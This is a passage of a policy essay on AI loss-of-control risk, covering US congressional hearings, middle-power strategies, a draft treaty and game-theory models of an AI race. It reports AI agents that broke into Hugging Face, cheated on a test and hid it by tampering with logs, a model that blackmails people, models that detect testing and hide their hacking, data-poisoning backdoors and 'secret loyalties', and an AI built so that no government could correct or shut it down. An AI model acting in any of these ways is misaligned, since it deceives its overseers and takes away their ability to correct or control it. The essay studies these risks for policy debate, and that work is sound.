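Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, spoke next, of the threat from the CCP "if we do not win this AI race". He asked Clark what the country most needed to do to win, and Clark named electricity, then computing power, then government standards for safety. Moran then described, quite accurately, the prospect of AI systems that do their own research and solve problems in ways people cannot always control. He asked how the United States could harness this while keeping Chinese systems from doing the same. Clark answered that you wouldn't want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally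 tries to blackmail people. He said the country had to work on that problem, "or else, you will lose the race".

Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall replied that the danger starts once an AI system can "take control of its own destiny" and build its successors. He said the government had to get involved in testing at that point. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and that the country had to win the race.

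Beall's red line applies to any developer, and American companies have since moved towards it. At Anthropic, for example, AI-led research increased during 2026. If Beall was right about where the danger begins, a policy that stopped only China from crossing the line would not restrain the developers closest to it.

This sequence suggests that legislators can easily take a warning about AI itself as one more reason to beat China. Moran recognized the danger and understood automated research better than most people did in 2025, but he treated it as something for America to master and deny to China. Clark made this easier by presenting safety as a way to win. That may be the most persuasive argument for such a committee, but it gives members no reason to slow down if safety and winning ever conflict.

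One hearing cannot show that legislators usually react this way. Members of this committee are supposed to ask about China, and each brings prepared questions, so Moran would probably have talked about the race whatever Tokuda had said. Of the 14 members who questioned the witnesses, four (two from each party) raised AI acting against its makers' wishes or beyond their control. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Mowshowitz still found "way too much obsession with 'beat China'", and the transcript fits both descriptions.

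### Witnesses on China in 2026

Witnesses at several hearings in 2026 described China as the main danger. In January, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) shaped the discussion at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. In April, the select committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American AI.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, was one of the April witnesses. He argued in his written statement, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), that Chinese companies increasingly compete by copying. In a "distillation attack", a company opens fraudulent accounts, asks an American model huge numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had reported more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Mahmood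 thought copying might explain why China's best models stay about seven months behind America's, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. The steady gap could have other causes, such as a shortage of chips, and Mahmood conceded that nobody knows how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

The part of Mahmood's statement closest to loss of control is about sabotage. Someone who slips manipulated text into a model's training data can give the model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to backdoor a model with 13 billion parameters, and larger models did not require more. Mahmood warned that Chinese agents might go further and give an American model "secret loyalties", so that it worked for China in many settings without any trigger.

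A model like that would be misaligned, and an engineer who found it deceiving its users might not be able to tell whether a spy or an accident of training had caused the deception. Mahmood discussed only spies, so most of the proposed remedies concern security: security standards for AI companies, simulated attacks run by the National Security Agency, and protection for whistleblowers who report security flaws.

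Some of these measures would help with accidents too. Mahmood also suggested giving $50 million to $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models. It had received only $30 million since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff. Clark had wanted CAISI to test for behaviour like blackmail. An argument about China can therefore help secure funding for safety work, if the testers look for more than Chinese sabotage.

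In June, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, warned the Senate Banking Committee that AI lets governments track and coerce people individually, using voice recordings, location data, purchases and medical records (*AI and the American Dream*, Feith, 2026). His concern was whether governments with that power would answer to elections, courts and public debate. Like the sovereignty argument, his argument is about power and doesn't depend on an estimate of deaths. But Feith feared Beijing's power, and he did not discuss AI that escapes everyone's control.

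Feith proposed keeping chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing away from China. He told senators that this was compatible with light regulation at home, which is true if the danger is a foreign government. If the danger is the AI itself, export controls might give governments more time, but they don't prevent an American system from going wrong.

### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

On 30 September 2026, a Senate homeland security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the Risk Evaluation Act, held a hearing called "Rogue AI". Bernie Sanders had scheduled a private Senate briefing on AI dangers for two weeks earlier, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). The hearing is a useful comparison with the one in June 2025 because it was about AI agents and the subcommittee had no special interest in China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's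 chief executive, declined an invitation to testify.

Much of the hearing was about the attack on Hugging Face. Chris Painter, who runs the testing organisation METR, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and around 700 of them took part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, called such incidents "our warning shots".

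Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, also described a race, but between two American companies. In his spoken testimony, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other to superintelligence and planned to reach it by automating AI research. He put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at about 50%. If they succeeded, he said, people would be like the board of directors of a company whose employees were all AIs, and would rely on those AIs to explain what was going on.

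He gave three reasons why people might not notice if these systems were misaligned: the models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. He did not name a foreign rival or give a death toll.

Beall had offered Moran this same danger as a red line, but Kokotajlo drew a different conclusion from it. He wanted the companies to be much more open, since METR had been able to investigate only one incident, with six days on site. He also wanted the government to intervene to move companies' computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for this research, and cutting that to, say, 10% would slow them down considerably while leaving more for customers and safety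 work.

Some senators still raised competition with China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said lawmakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China did not do the same. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but also wanted development to continue, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

Ernst's objection is weaker if what Congress heard about China earlier that year is true. Mahmood argued that Chinese companies depend on copying American models. If so, an American pause would leave them less to copy, and China would slow down whether it wanted to or not. Feith also gave evidence of an American lead, citing an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Neither Mahmood nor Feith proposed a pause in their written statements.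 China could still catch up during a long pause, but the American lead is large enough to allow some caution.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged what he called "this whole China hypothesis". He asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents run wild in its economy. China's official framework on AI safety supports his doubt. However, a government can police what agents do on its networks and still rush to train more capable models. It may also want control without knowing how to get it. When Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", and said researchers had no reliable way to monitor such systems.

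Hawley was more interested in who should pay. He suggested a rule of "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a company pays even if nobody can prove it was careless or meant harm. This gives companies a reason to be careful without any reference to China, but it would be of little use after an AI takeover because no court could enforce the judgment.

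Members also bring up China at hearings about other subjects, but at this one they gave other answers too. This may be because the committee was different, or because American agents had by then attacked an actual company, whereas in 2025 Clark could only describe an experiment. Liu's account is also a news story, and reporters tend to pick the liveliest exchanges.

### Outside Congress

City councillors have less reason to ask about a rival power, because cities do not conduct foreign policy. On 5 October, former AI insiders warned the New York City Council about losing control of AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. A city can ask companies hard questions, but it can do little about a superintelligence built elsewhere.

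In Britain, some of the clearest exchanges have been between parliamentarians and the government, as when a peer raised MI5's warning in the House of Lords, or when Andy Burnham appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee. In the American exchanges, Tokuda was questioning outside experts, who could only tell her whether the danger was real, while the British members were questioning people who could also tell them what the government would do about it.

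## Proposals for countries that do not build frontier AI

A middle power is a state with real influence that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI, such as Britain, Canada, Germany or Japan. The sovereignty argument is different for these countries because they could lose power either to an AI that nobody controls or to whichever superpower controls one. They cannot avoid these dangers by winning the AI race themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%. American companies were on course to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion.

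America's allies experienced the risk of depending on American AI in June 2026, when the United States put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, it had applied such controls to chips before, but never to an AI model. Officials cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests that Washington may have wanted to block Fable for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were convenient. If so, whole countries lost access to the best AI available because of an argument that was not about them. The government lifted the controls after about two weeks, but customers, especially in Europe, had learned that it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model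 is back*, thinks nothing can undo that lesson.

### The Vassal's Wager

Most middle powers already rely on a superpower for protection, and their obvious plan is to stay close to it. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, by Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and two colleagues, calls this the "Vassal's Wager". A country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will develop superintelligence first and then respect its ally's sovereignty.

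Amadori and colleagues assume that once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest, so its lead can only grow. Eventually it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on all other countries and keep doing so. They think the race would end in one of three ways: one side wins, people lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks its rival's AI programme and starts a major war.

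The smaller ally is therefore betting that its patron will win the race to superintelligence, keep control of what it builds, avoid war, and then leave the ally's independence alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these has a 70% chance if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all four is then about 24%. The ally can do little to make the last one more likely, because it would have no recourse against a country with superintelligence.

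A 24% chance may still be the best available. Leaving an alliance does not slow the superpowers, and the country that left would face the same war or the same rogue AI without a protector. The wager also looks better if followers can keep copying the leader, as Chinese companies have until now, since the winner might then never get so far ahead. Amadori and colleagues think middle powers have a better option, which they set out in a second paper in 2025.

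### A coalition to stop both superpowers

In the second paper, middle powers act together to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. Members accept limits on their own AI research and let others verify that they are keeping to them. They then put pressure on everyone outside:

- Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services.
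- If an outsider's research crosses an agreed red line, members impose penalties that grow with the danger, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
- They take each step together, so that the outsider cannot single out one country for revenge.

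The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that no country has to confront a superpower almost alone. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of global output, but they would miss the population threshold because they have less than 10% of the world's people. The countries that make the machines and memory chips could not bring the agreement into force without India, or several countries as large as Brazil or Nigeria.

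Amadori and colleagues hope that a growing coalition would eventually lead the superpowers to oppose an AI race, because either one could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone.

The plan's main weakness is that the United States could divide the coalition instead of confronting all of it, for example by offering one member privileged access to its models and threatening to withdraw troops from another. When a reader raised this objection, Amadori called it a good point that the first version of the proposal had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. But a superpower could compensate a defector for those penalties. Amadori relied more on leaders' convictions, arguing that a bribe should not tempt those who believe the United States will end up dismantling their state even if superintelligence goes as well as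 it can.

Fear of losing sovereignty could hold the coalition together even if some leaders trust engineers to keep AI under control. But more familiar fears may outweigh it. A Polish or South Korean minister, for example, may worry more about losing American protection next year than about losing independence to a superintelligence in five years.

Leaders who think they are a few years from total victory might also put up with almost any sanctions. Amadori answers that economic isolation could at least slow their programmes while middle powers prepared military deterrence. But a Canadian threat to bomb a data centre in Texas would be hard to believe, and if Americans did believe it, it could help to start the war that the coalition exists to prevent. A government that fears domination but not extinction might prefer to build its own nuclear weapons, which could cost less than a long trade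 war and would not require it to share control of its policy.

ControlAI also wants a coalition of countries that treat superintelligence as a vital threat to their national security, and it counts extinction as a threat they all share. Des Browne, writing for RUSI, would start with a milder step, a ban on superintelligence within Britain. Andy Burnham asks for far less than any of these in his Manchester Compact.

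### Davidson's plan to bind an ally

Tom Davidson expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to grow so fast that it might produce 99% of the world's GDP. In his plan *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, which the research group Forethought published in 2026, the main threat is an obedient AI that belongs to an ally.

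Davidson starts from the fact that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China. They should give it, and in return demand AI on the same commercial terms as American companies get, with comparable access for their armed forces. Several steps would make it costlier to cut them off:

- hosting secure data centres for AI companies
- investing in those companies
- using a lot of AI themselves

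If Washington still refused, allies should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. Later, allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

Countries that do not build frontier AI might need only access to it. AI creates value in combination with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States, so much of the profit could be too. Davidson advises middle powers against developing their own frontier models because catching up would be very hard.

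He also proposes that if the United States pulls too far ahead, middle powers should ask for a pause and, if they do not get one, demand that American developers build superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, but its AI would never attack its allies or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty.

Davidson himself raises the most serious objection, which is that American leaders could break this promise if they could retrain the AI, replace it, switch it off or bomb its data centres. Binding them completely would require the United States to hand military and political power to the AI permanently. To verify this, allies would need to know that people could not overpower the AI. They could not learn that by inspecting how developers had trained it, and Davidson compares the task to predicting "who would win this civil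 war".

The full version would protect the sovereignty of America's allies by ending America's own. No American government could correct or shut down the system, so the United States would have consented to losing control of it. If the system's training had gone subtly wrong, the allies would have demanded a system that would conquer them. Leaders would need far better evidence of alignment than anyone can now provide, as the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham made clear.

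A partial version of Davidson's plan is more plausible. US allies could ask now to see the rules that govern the US government's AI systems, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Davidson urges them to start early because their leverage will shrink as the United States grows. Meanwhile, under his plan, they would help one superpower get ahead of the other. He lists fiercer competition among the risks of a world with several strong powers, and admits that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could speed up its arrival.

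### Leicht's $500 billion project

In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, works out what middle powers would need if they could not trust the United States at all. He wrote the essay just after the Fable shutdown. He imagines frontier systems so powerful that they threaten the state's monopoly on violence and make their owners as powerful as any nation. This is close to the language of the sovereignty argument, but Leicht sees the owner as the danger. He argues that if allies cannot rely on that owner, they need a frontier system of their own.

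Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for some 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Staff would cost about $65 billion, partly because top researchers would give up valuable shares in American companies to join. Another $80 billion would go on energy subsidies, payments to regions with data centres and similar measures to keep voters' support, which he calls "a package of bribes". He told 80,000 Hours that he expects the total to rise by around $100 billion for every six months of delay.

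The European Union, Canada and Australia would probably have to start without other countries. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their ties to Washington, but would still let them. A private company would do the technical work, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company.

The project is meant to reduce the need for American AI, but it would require American chips. Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would withhold Dutch lithography machines and other supplies that American AI depends on if the US government blocked the chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips and would suffer from a shortage of parts, might then lobby for the project. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet because it uses up leverage that members could have used for something else.

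Defection could ruin this plan too, because the United States might tempt a member away with data centres and exemptions from its export controls. Leicht would make members commit most of their money irrevocably. Even so, he concludes, "In the real world, none of this will happen". He prefers to manage dependence through deals with American companies. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting AI to use.

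He rejects a cheaper version that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington withholds its best models, second-best ones will not protect anyone, and if it doesn't, countries can buy American ones. This argument is too simple, because a reserve model could keep hospitals and tax offices running through a two-week shutdown like the one in June, even if it could not win a war.

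The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, worries that such an expensive plan makes doing nothing look sensible. He proposes that middle powers first pool their leverage over the supply chain to bargain for access to American models. If that failed, the same coalition could build its own. The United States could still get members to leave one by one, but the coalition would find this out before spending $500 billion. Before the Fable affair, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* had already proposed that mid-sized economies pool their resources to challenge the leaders.

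None of this makes superintelligence easier to control. Leicht's company would hire researchers from American laboratories and follow the methods they know, so it would inherit their problems with alignment. It would also add another competitor at the frontier. Leicht would still ban closed loops in which AI keeps improving AI, because governments could hardly monitor them. But he opposes a general slowdown, which he thinks would hurt the United States more than China.

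### Sovereign AI as governments practise it

Most governments that talk about sovereign AI want something smaller than Leicht's project, and they worry about foreign access to their data as well as about a supplier cutting them off. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, which has pushed even close allies towards domestic data centres and open models.

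Since most countries cannot be fully independent in AI, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests four ways to gain some control. A country can specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, align with a superpower, share costs with its neighbours, or hedge by mixing suppliers. Japan hedges by using American chips and cloud services while investing in Japanese-language models for government. The United Arab Emirates has aligned itself with the United States, trading money and energy for access to advanced models. Chatham House regards this as the strategic choice of a valued partner rather than a vassal. The arrangement still depends on the United States continuing to supply AI, and the Emirates would have no better remedy than any other country if the United States gained superintelligence and lost interest in the partnership.

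Specialising is the most promising of the four for a country that wants its own leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House recommends auditing supply chains for similar strengths, concentrating investment on one or two, and blocking foreign takeovers of important companies. It now considers Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss, though many people at the time saw the sale as a vote of confidence in British AI.

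A country that controls a bottleneck in the AI supply chain may not be able to use it. According to guywj, ASML's chipmaking machines have given the Netherlands almost no leverage over the United States and have attracted more American pressure, because the United States can retaliate through trade, finance and defence. This is the weakest part of the case for specialisation, and it is also a serious problem for Davidson and Leicht, who both rely on the same kind of machines. Members of a coalition might do better by acting together, but nobody has properly tried.

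Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that governments promise to buy from each other's AI companies, which would give those companies reliable customers. Kahn notes that before Burnham took office in Britain, his advisers were reportedly planning to reduce the country's dependence on large American technology companies. Burnham has since announced an AI defence partnership with Washington. The two policies are compatible, but together they suggest that Britain is hedging.

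None of these policies would help much against an AI that escaped control abroad, because a government can only order data centres in its own country to shut down.

### A treaty against extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, focuses on human extinction instead. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty whose preamble expresses the signatories' alarm that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

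The draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and require approval for training with more than 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into a monitored facility. Signatories would also restrict research that could make powerful AI cheaper to train. As a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, a state could sabotage or bomb a project to build superintelligence.

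Amadori and colleagues would readily borrow the MIRI draft's monitoring provisions, but the two proposals differ greatly on who is in charge. The draft gives control to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other member countries could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them and pass its own. A British university that wanted to train a model above the lower limit would need written approval, on site, from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

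The article on withdrawal mentions national sovereignty and lets a state leave with 12 months' notice. During that time, the state would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. Other states could still attack it if it later pursued superintelligence.

A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone should readily accept the treaty. One that mainly fears domination by Washington and Beijing may object that the treaty makes their domination law, even if only over AI. The deaths argument therefore supports the treaty more strongly than the sovereignty argument does. The more certain extinction seems, the less it matters who sits on the council, but if people would survive, the terms matter a great deal.

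Scher and colleagues answer that the council could grow to include other states with leverage over AI, and that a halt would also prevent any one country or company from gaining unrivalled power through superintelligence. They point out that people could support a halt without worrying about misalignment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes further and calls superintelligence a threat to the national security of every state. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their plan needs both superpowers from the start, whereas Amadori's coalition tries to begin without them.

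### The two beliefs that decide between banning and building

Amadori and Leicht both fear a loss of sovereignty, but in response Amadori favours a ban and Leicht favours a new frontier laboratory. They disagree mainly about whether people could control a superintelligence and whether the superpowers would keep their promises. The table shows roughly which policy suits each combination of beliefs.

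| | The superpowers would keep their promises | The superpowers would break their promises |
|---|---|---|
| People could control superintelligence | Ally with one of them and buy its AI | Build a frontier model with other middle powers |
| People could not control superintelligence | Join a ban led by the United States and China | Form a coalition strong enough to punish both |

Davidson's plan falls between the two upper boxes, because he trusts the United States only while its allies have some leverage over it, and would then like the promise built into the AI itself. Inspections also blur the line between the two lower boxes, since a country that can inspect a rival needs to trust it less.

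A government unsure of both answers can still block the sale of companies it would need under any of these plans, keep enough experts to judge foreign models, and avoid relying on a single supplier. But it cannot follow every plan at once, because they all use the same leverage. Davidson would use Europe's chipmaking machines to get access to American AI, Leicht to protect a rival laboratory, and Amadori to stop everyone. If the Netherlands carried out Davidson's threat and sold its best machines to China, it would have much less to withhold when it later asked China to stop.

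## What strategic models say about racing and restraint

Middle powers can put pressure on the United States and China, but those two countries decide for themselves whether to race. The usual argument for racing is that a rival would otherwise build superintelligence first, which would be worse. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that reasoning. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. That depends largely on whether a government fears its rival more than the AI.

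### A game with two states

This game is illustrative, with invented numbers. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, nobody builds it and each gets 0. If only one races, that state builds it. If both race, one of them builds it, with equal chances for each. With probability p, people then lose control of it and each state loses L. Otherwise the state that built it controls it and gains W, while its rival loses R.

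These are one state's expected payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −(1 − p)R − pL |
| State races | (1 − p)W − pL | (1 − p)(W − R)/2 − pL |

If the rival races, both payoffs include the term pL, so it does not affect the choice. The payoff from racing is higher by (1 − p)(W + R)/2, which is positive whenever p is below 1, so racing is then always the best reply.

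If the rival holds back, doing the same gives 0 and racing gives (1 − p)W − pL. Restraint is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p > W/(W + L).

Below this threshold a state should race whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. This also requires both states to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which they do if R is at least as large as W and there is some risk of losing control. Above the threshold the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The threshold does not depend on R, so however terrible defeat would be, two states above it would have no reason to race if they were certain of each other's restraint.

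In practice, a state would not be certain that its rival will hold back, so we need to know how confident it must be to hold back itself. Let p = 0.5, W = R = 10 and L = 20. The threshold is 10/30, or one third, and p is above it, so this is a trust dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing gives 5 − 10 = −5 and restraint gives 0, so racing is 5 worse. If the rival races, restraint gives −5 − 10 = −15 and racing gives −10, so restraint is 5 worse. Because the two mistakes are equally bad, a state should hold back if it is more than half sure that its rival will.

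When one mistake does more harm than the other, the confidence needed to hold back is the loss from wrongly holding back divided by the sum of the losses from both mistakes. The table keeps p at 0.5 and W at 10.

| Cost of defeat (R) and of losing control (L) | Cost of wrongly racing | Cost of wrongly holding back | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10, L = 20 | 5 | 5 | 5/10 = 1/2 |
| R = 30, L = 20 | 5 | 10 | 10/15 = 2/3 |
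| R = 10, L = 60 | 25 | 5 | 5/30 = 1/6 |
| R = 60, L = 60 | 25 | 17.5 | 17.5/42.5 = about 0.41 |

Restraint becomes harder if an adviser persuades a leader that defeat by a rival would be three times as bad as they had thought. It becomes much easier if the adviser persuades them of the same thing about losing control of the AI, which also lowers the threshold for p from one third to one seventh.

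The sovereignty argument could have both effects. It raises L for a government that expects most people to survive a takeover. But a government that values its independence highly will also dread conquest, which raises R. In the last row of the table, where the two losses are equally bad, the state needs to be about 41% sure of its rival. That requirement is easier to meet than the one in the first row but much harder than the one in the third.

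The result also depends on p. If R and L are equal and much larger than W, the confidence needed approaches (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is about 33% when p is 0.5 and about 82% when p is 0.1. A leader who cares mainly about sovereignty and thinks engineers will probably keep control (a low p) must therefore trust the rival a great deal.

The game has only two players, who share an estimate of p and choose once. If Washington puts p at 0.2 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, with the other numbers as in the first row, Washington should race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing should then race too. So one confident government is enough to start a race. The game also leaves out companies, which build the AI in the United States and may care more about W than about R.

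The result also depends on p being the same whether one state races or both do, but competition might well make developers more careless. If a lone racer had a 50% chance of losing control but two racers had more than a 75% chance, then with the numbers in the first row a state should hold back even if its rival was racing.

### Unequal states, and companies that only want profits

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar model in which one state can be ahead. Racing is faster than pausing, but if the racer wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence later and safely. The paper measures the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win.

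When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both should race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, and above that each should pause whatever the other does. Both thresholds fall if the winner's prize is smaller or if there is more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

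The result is less comforting when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. The formulas then imply that the leader should pause, even against a racing rival, once losing control is about as bad as winning is good. But the state behind should keep racing until losing control is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. So a large American lead would give the United States good reason to be cautious, but it would not ensure that China was cautious too.

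Roussel and colleagues also think governments increasingly see losing control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Bletchley summit. This evidence is out of date for the United States, since Donald Trump has set out to undo Biden's measures.

Other models add more realistic features. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that states earn on the way to AGI and their beliefs about when it will arrive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents another model from RAND, suggests that risks that accumulate during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

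*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that continually choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the better firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race between firms is the only stable outcome if the risk is low. If the risk is moderate, the firms may race or keep pace with safety research, and if it is high, only keeping pace is stable. So even firms with no concern for human life or any state's survival can have a reason to slow down if they consider the danger great enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

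Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but in one version of the model, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can improve their AI. Secrecy makes restraint harder because when rivals learn of a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before they respond, so it has more to gain by cheating.

### Why winning could be as dangerous as losing

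The case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions are true, racing endangers the state that does it.

The first danger is war, because a country that expected to be at America's mercy would have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid such an attack. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then it is not racing and the United States has no need to beat it. The United States might hide the project, but that would be hard with data centres of the size required. Or the rival might think it could win, which means the race is close and the leader has little time to spare for safety. This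 last case is a problem for Dario Amodei's hope of using an American lead to build AI more carefully.

If war did not stop the project, the United States would still have to control what it had built. A system able to defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat the American one. It would also have to improve very quickly to keep rivals from catching up, which would leave engineers little time to learn how to control it.

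Even a perfectly obedient system would give whoever ran it the power to ignore Congress and the courts. A country could therefore escape one of the four threats to sovereignty, a rival state, and still succumb to another, a faction at home.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a state may sometimes have reason to build superintelligence. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build it and expects a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If the United States stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead and that this will lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will build, because building carries the lower risk.

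That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that arguing from sovereignty will produce restraint. Suppose Chinese developers would also have a 10% chance of losing control. By stopping, the United States would cut the risk to human survival from 10% to 2%. A government that cared only about survival should therefore stop, while one that considered subjugation as bad as extinction should carry on. (The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the chance that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.)

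An agreement could change the American government's choice by lowering the 20% to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because they see the race as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Cooperation looks easy here because the payoffs value mutual restraint so highly.

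Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections need not be perfect. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of their paper, adds that the worse states expect a race to be, the weaker the inspections they can tolerate. The two-state game shows how imperfect inspections might be enough. Suppose a government thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival is keeping to an agreement, and inspectors would find a secret project 80% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68%. That is enough for every row in the table of confidence levels, though only just for the row where the loss from defeat is 30.

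States have rarely agreed to control arms, partly because inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also learn things that would help their side win a war. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because developing it would need enormous data centres that are easy to tell apart from those used for ordinary civilian AI, and no economy would depend on it yet.

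This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. AI companies use their commercial models to help build the next ones, so a data centre that serves customers by day could run AI research at night. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, and companies and armies would be reluctant to let them. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

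### Deterrence by sabotage

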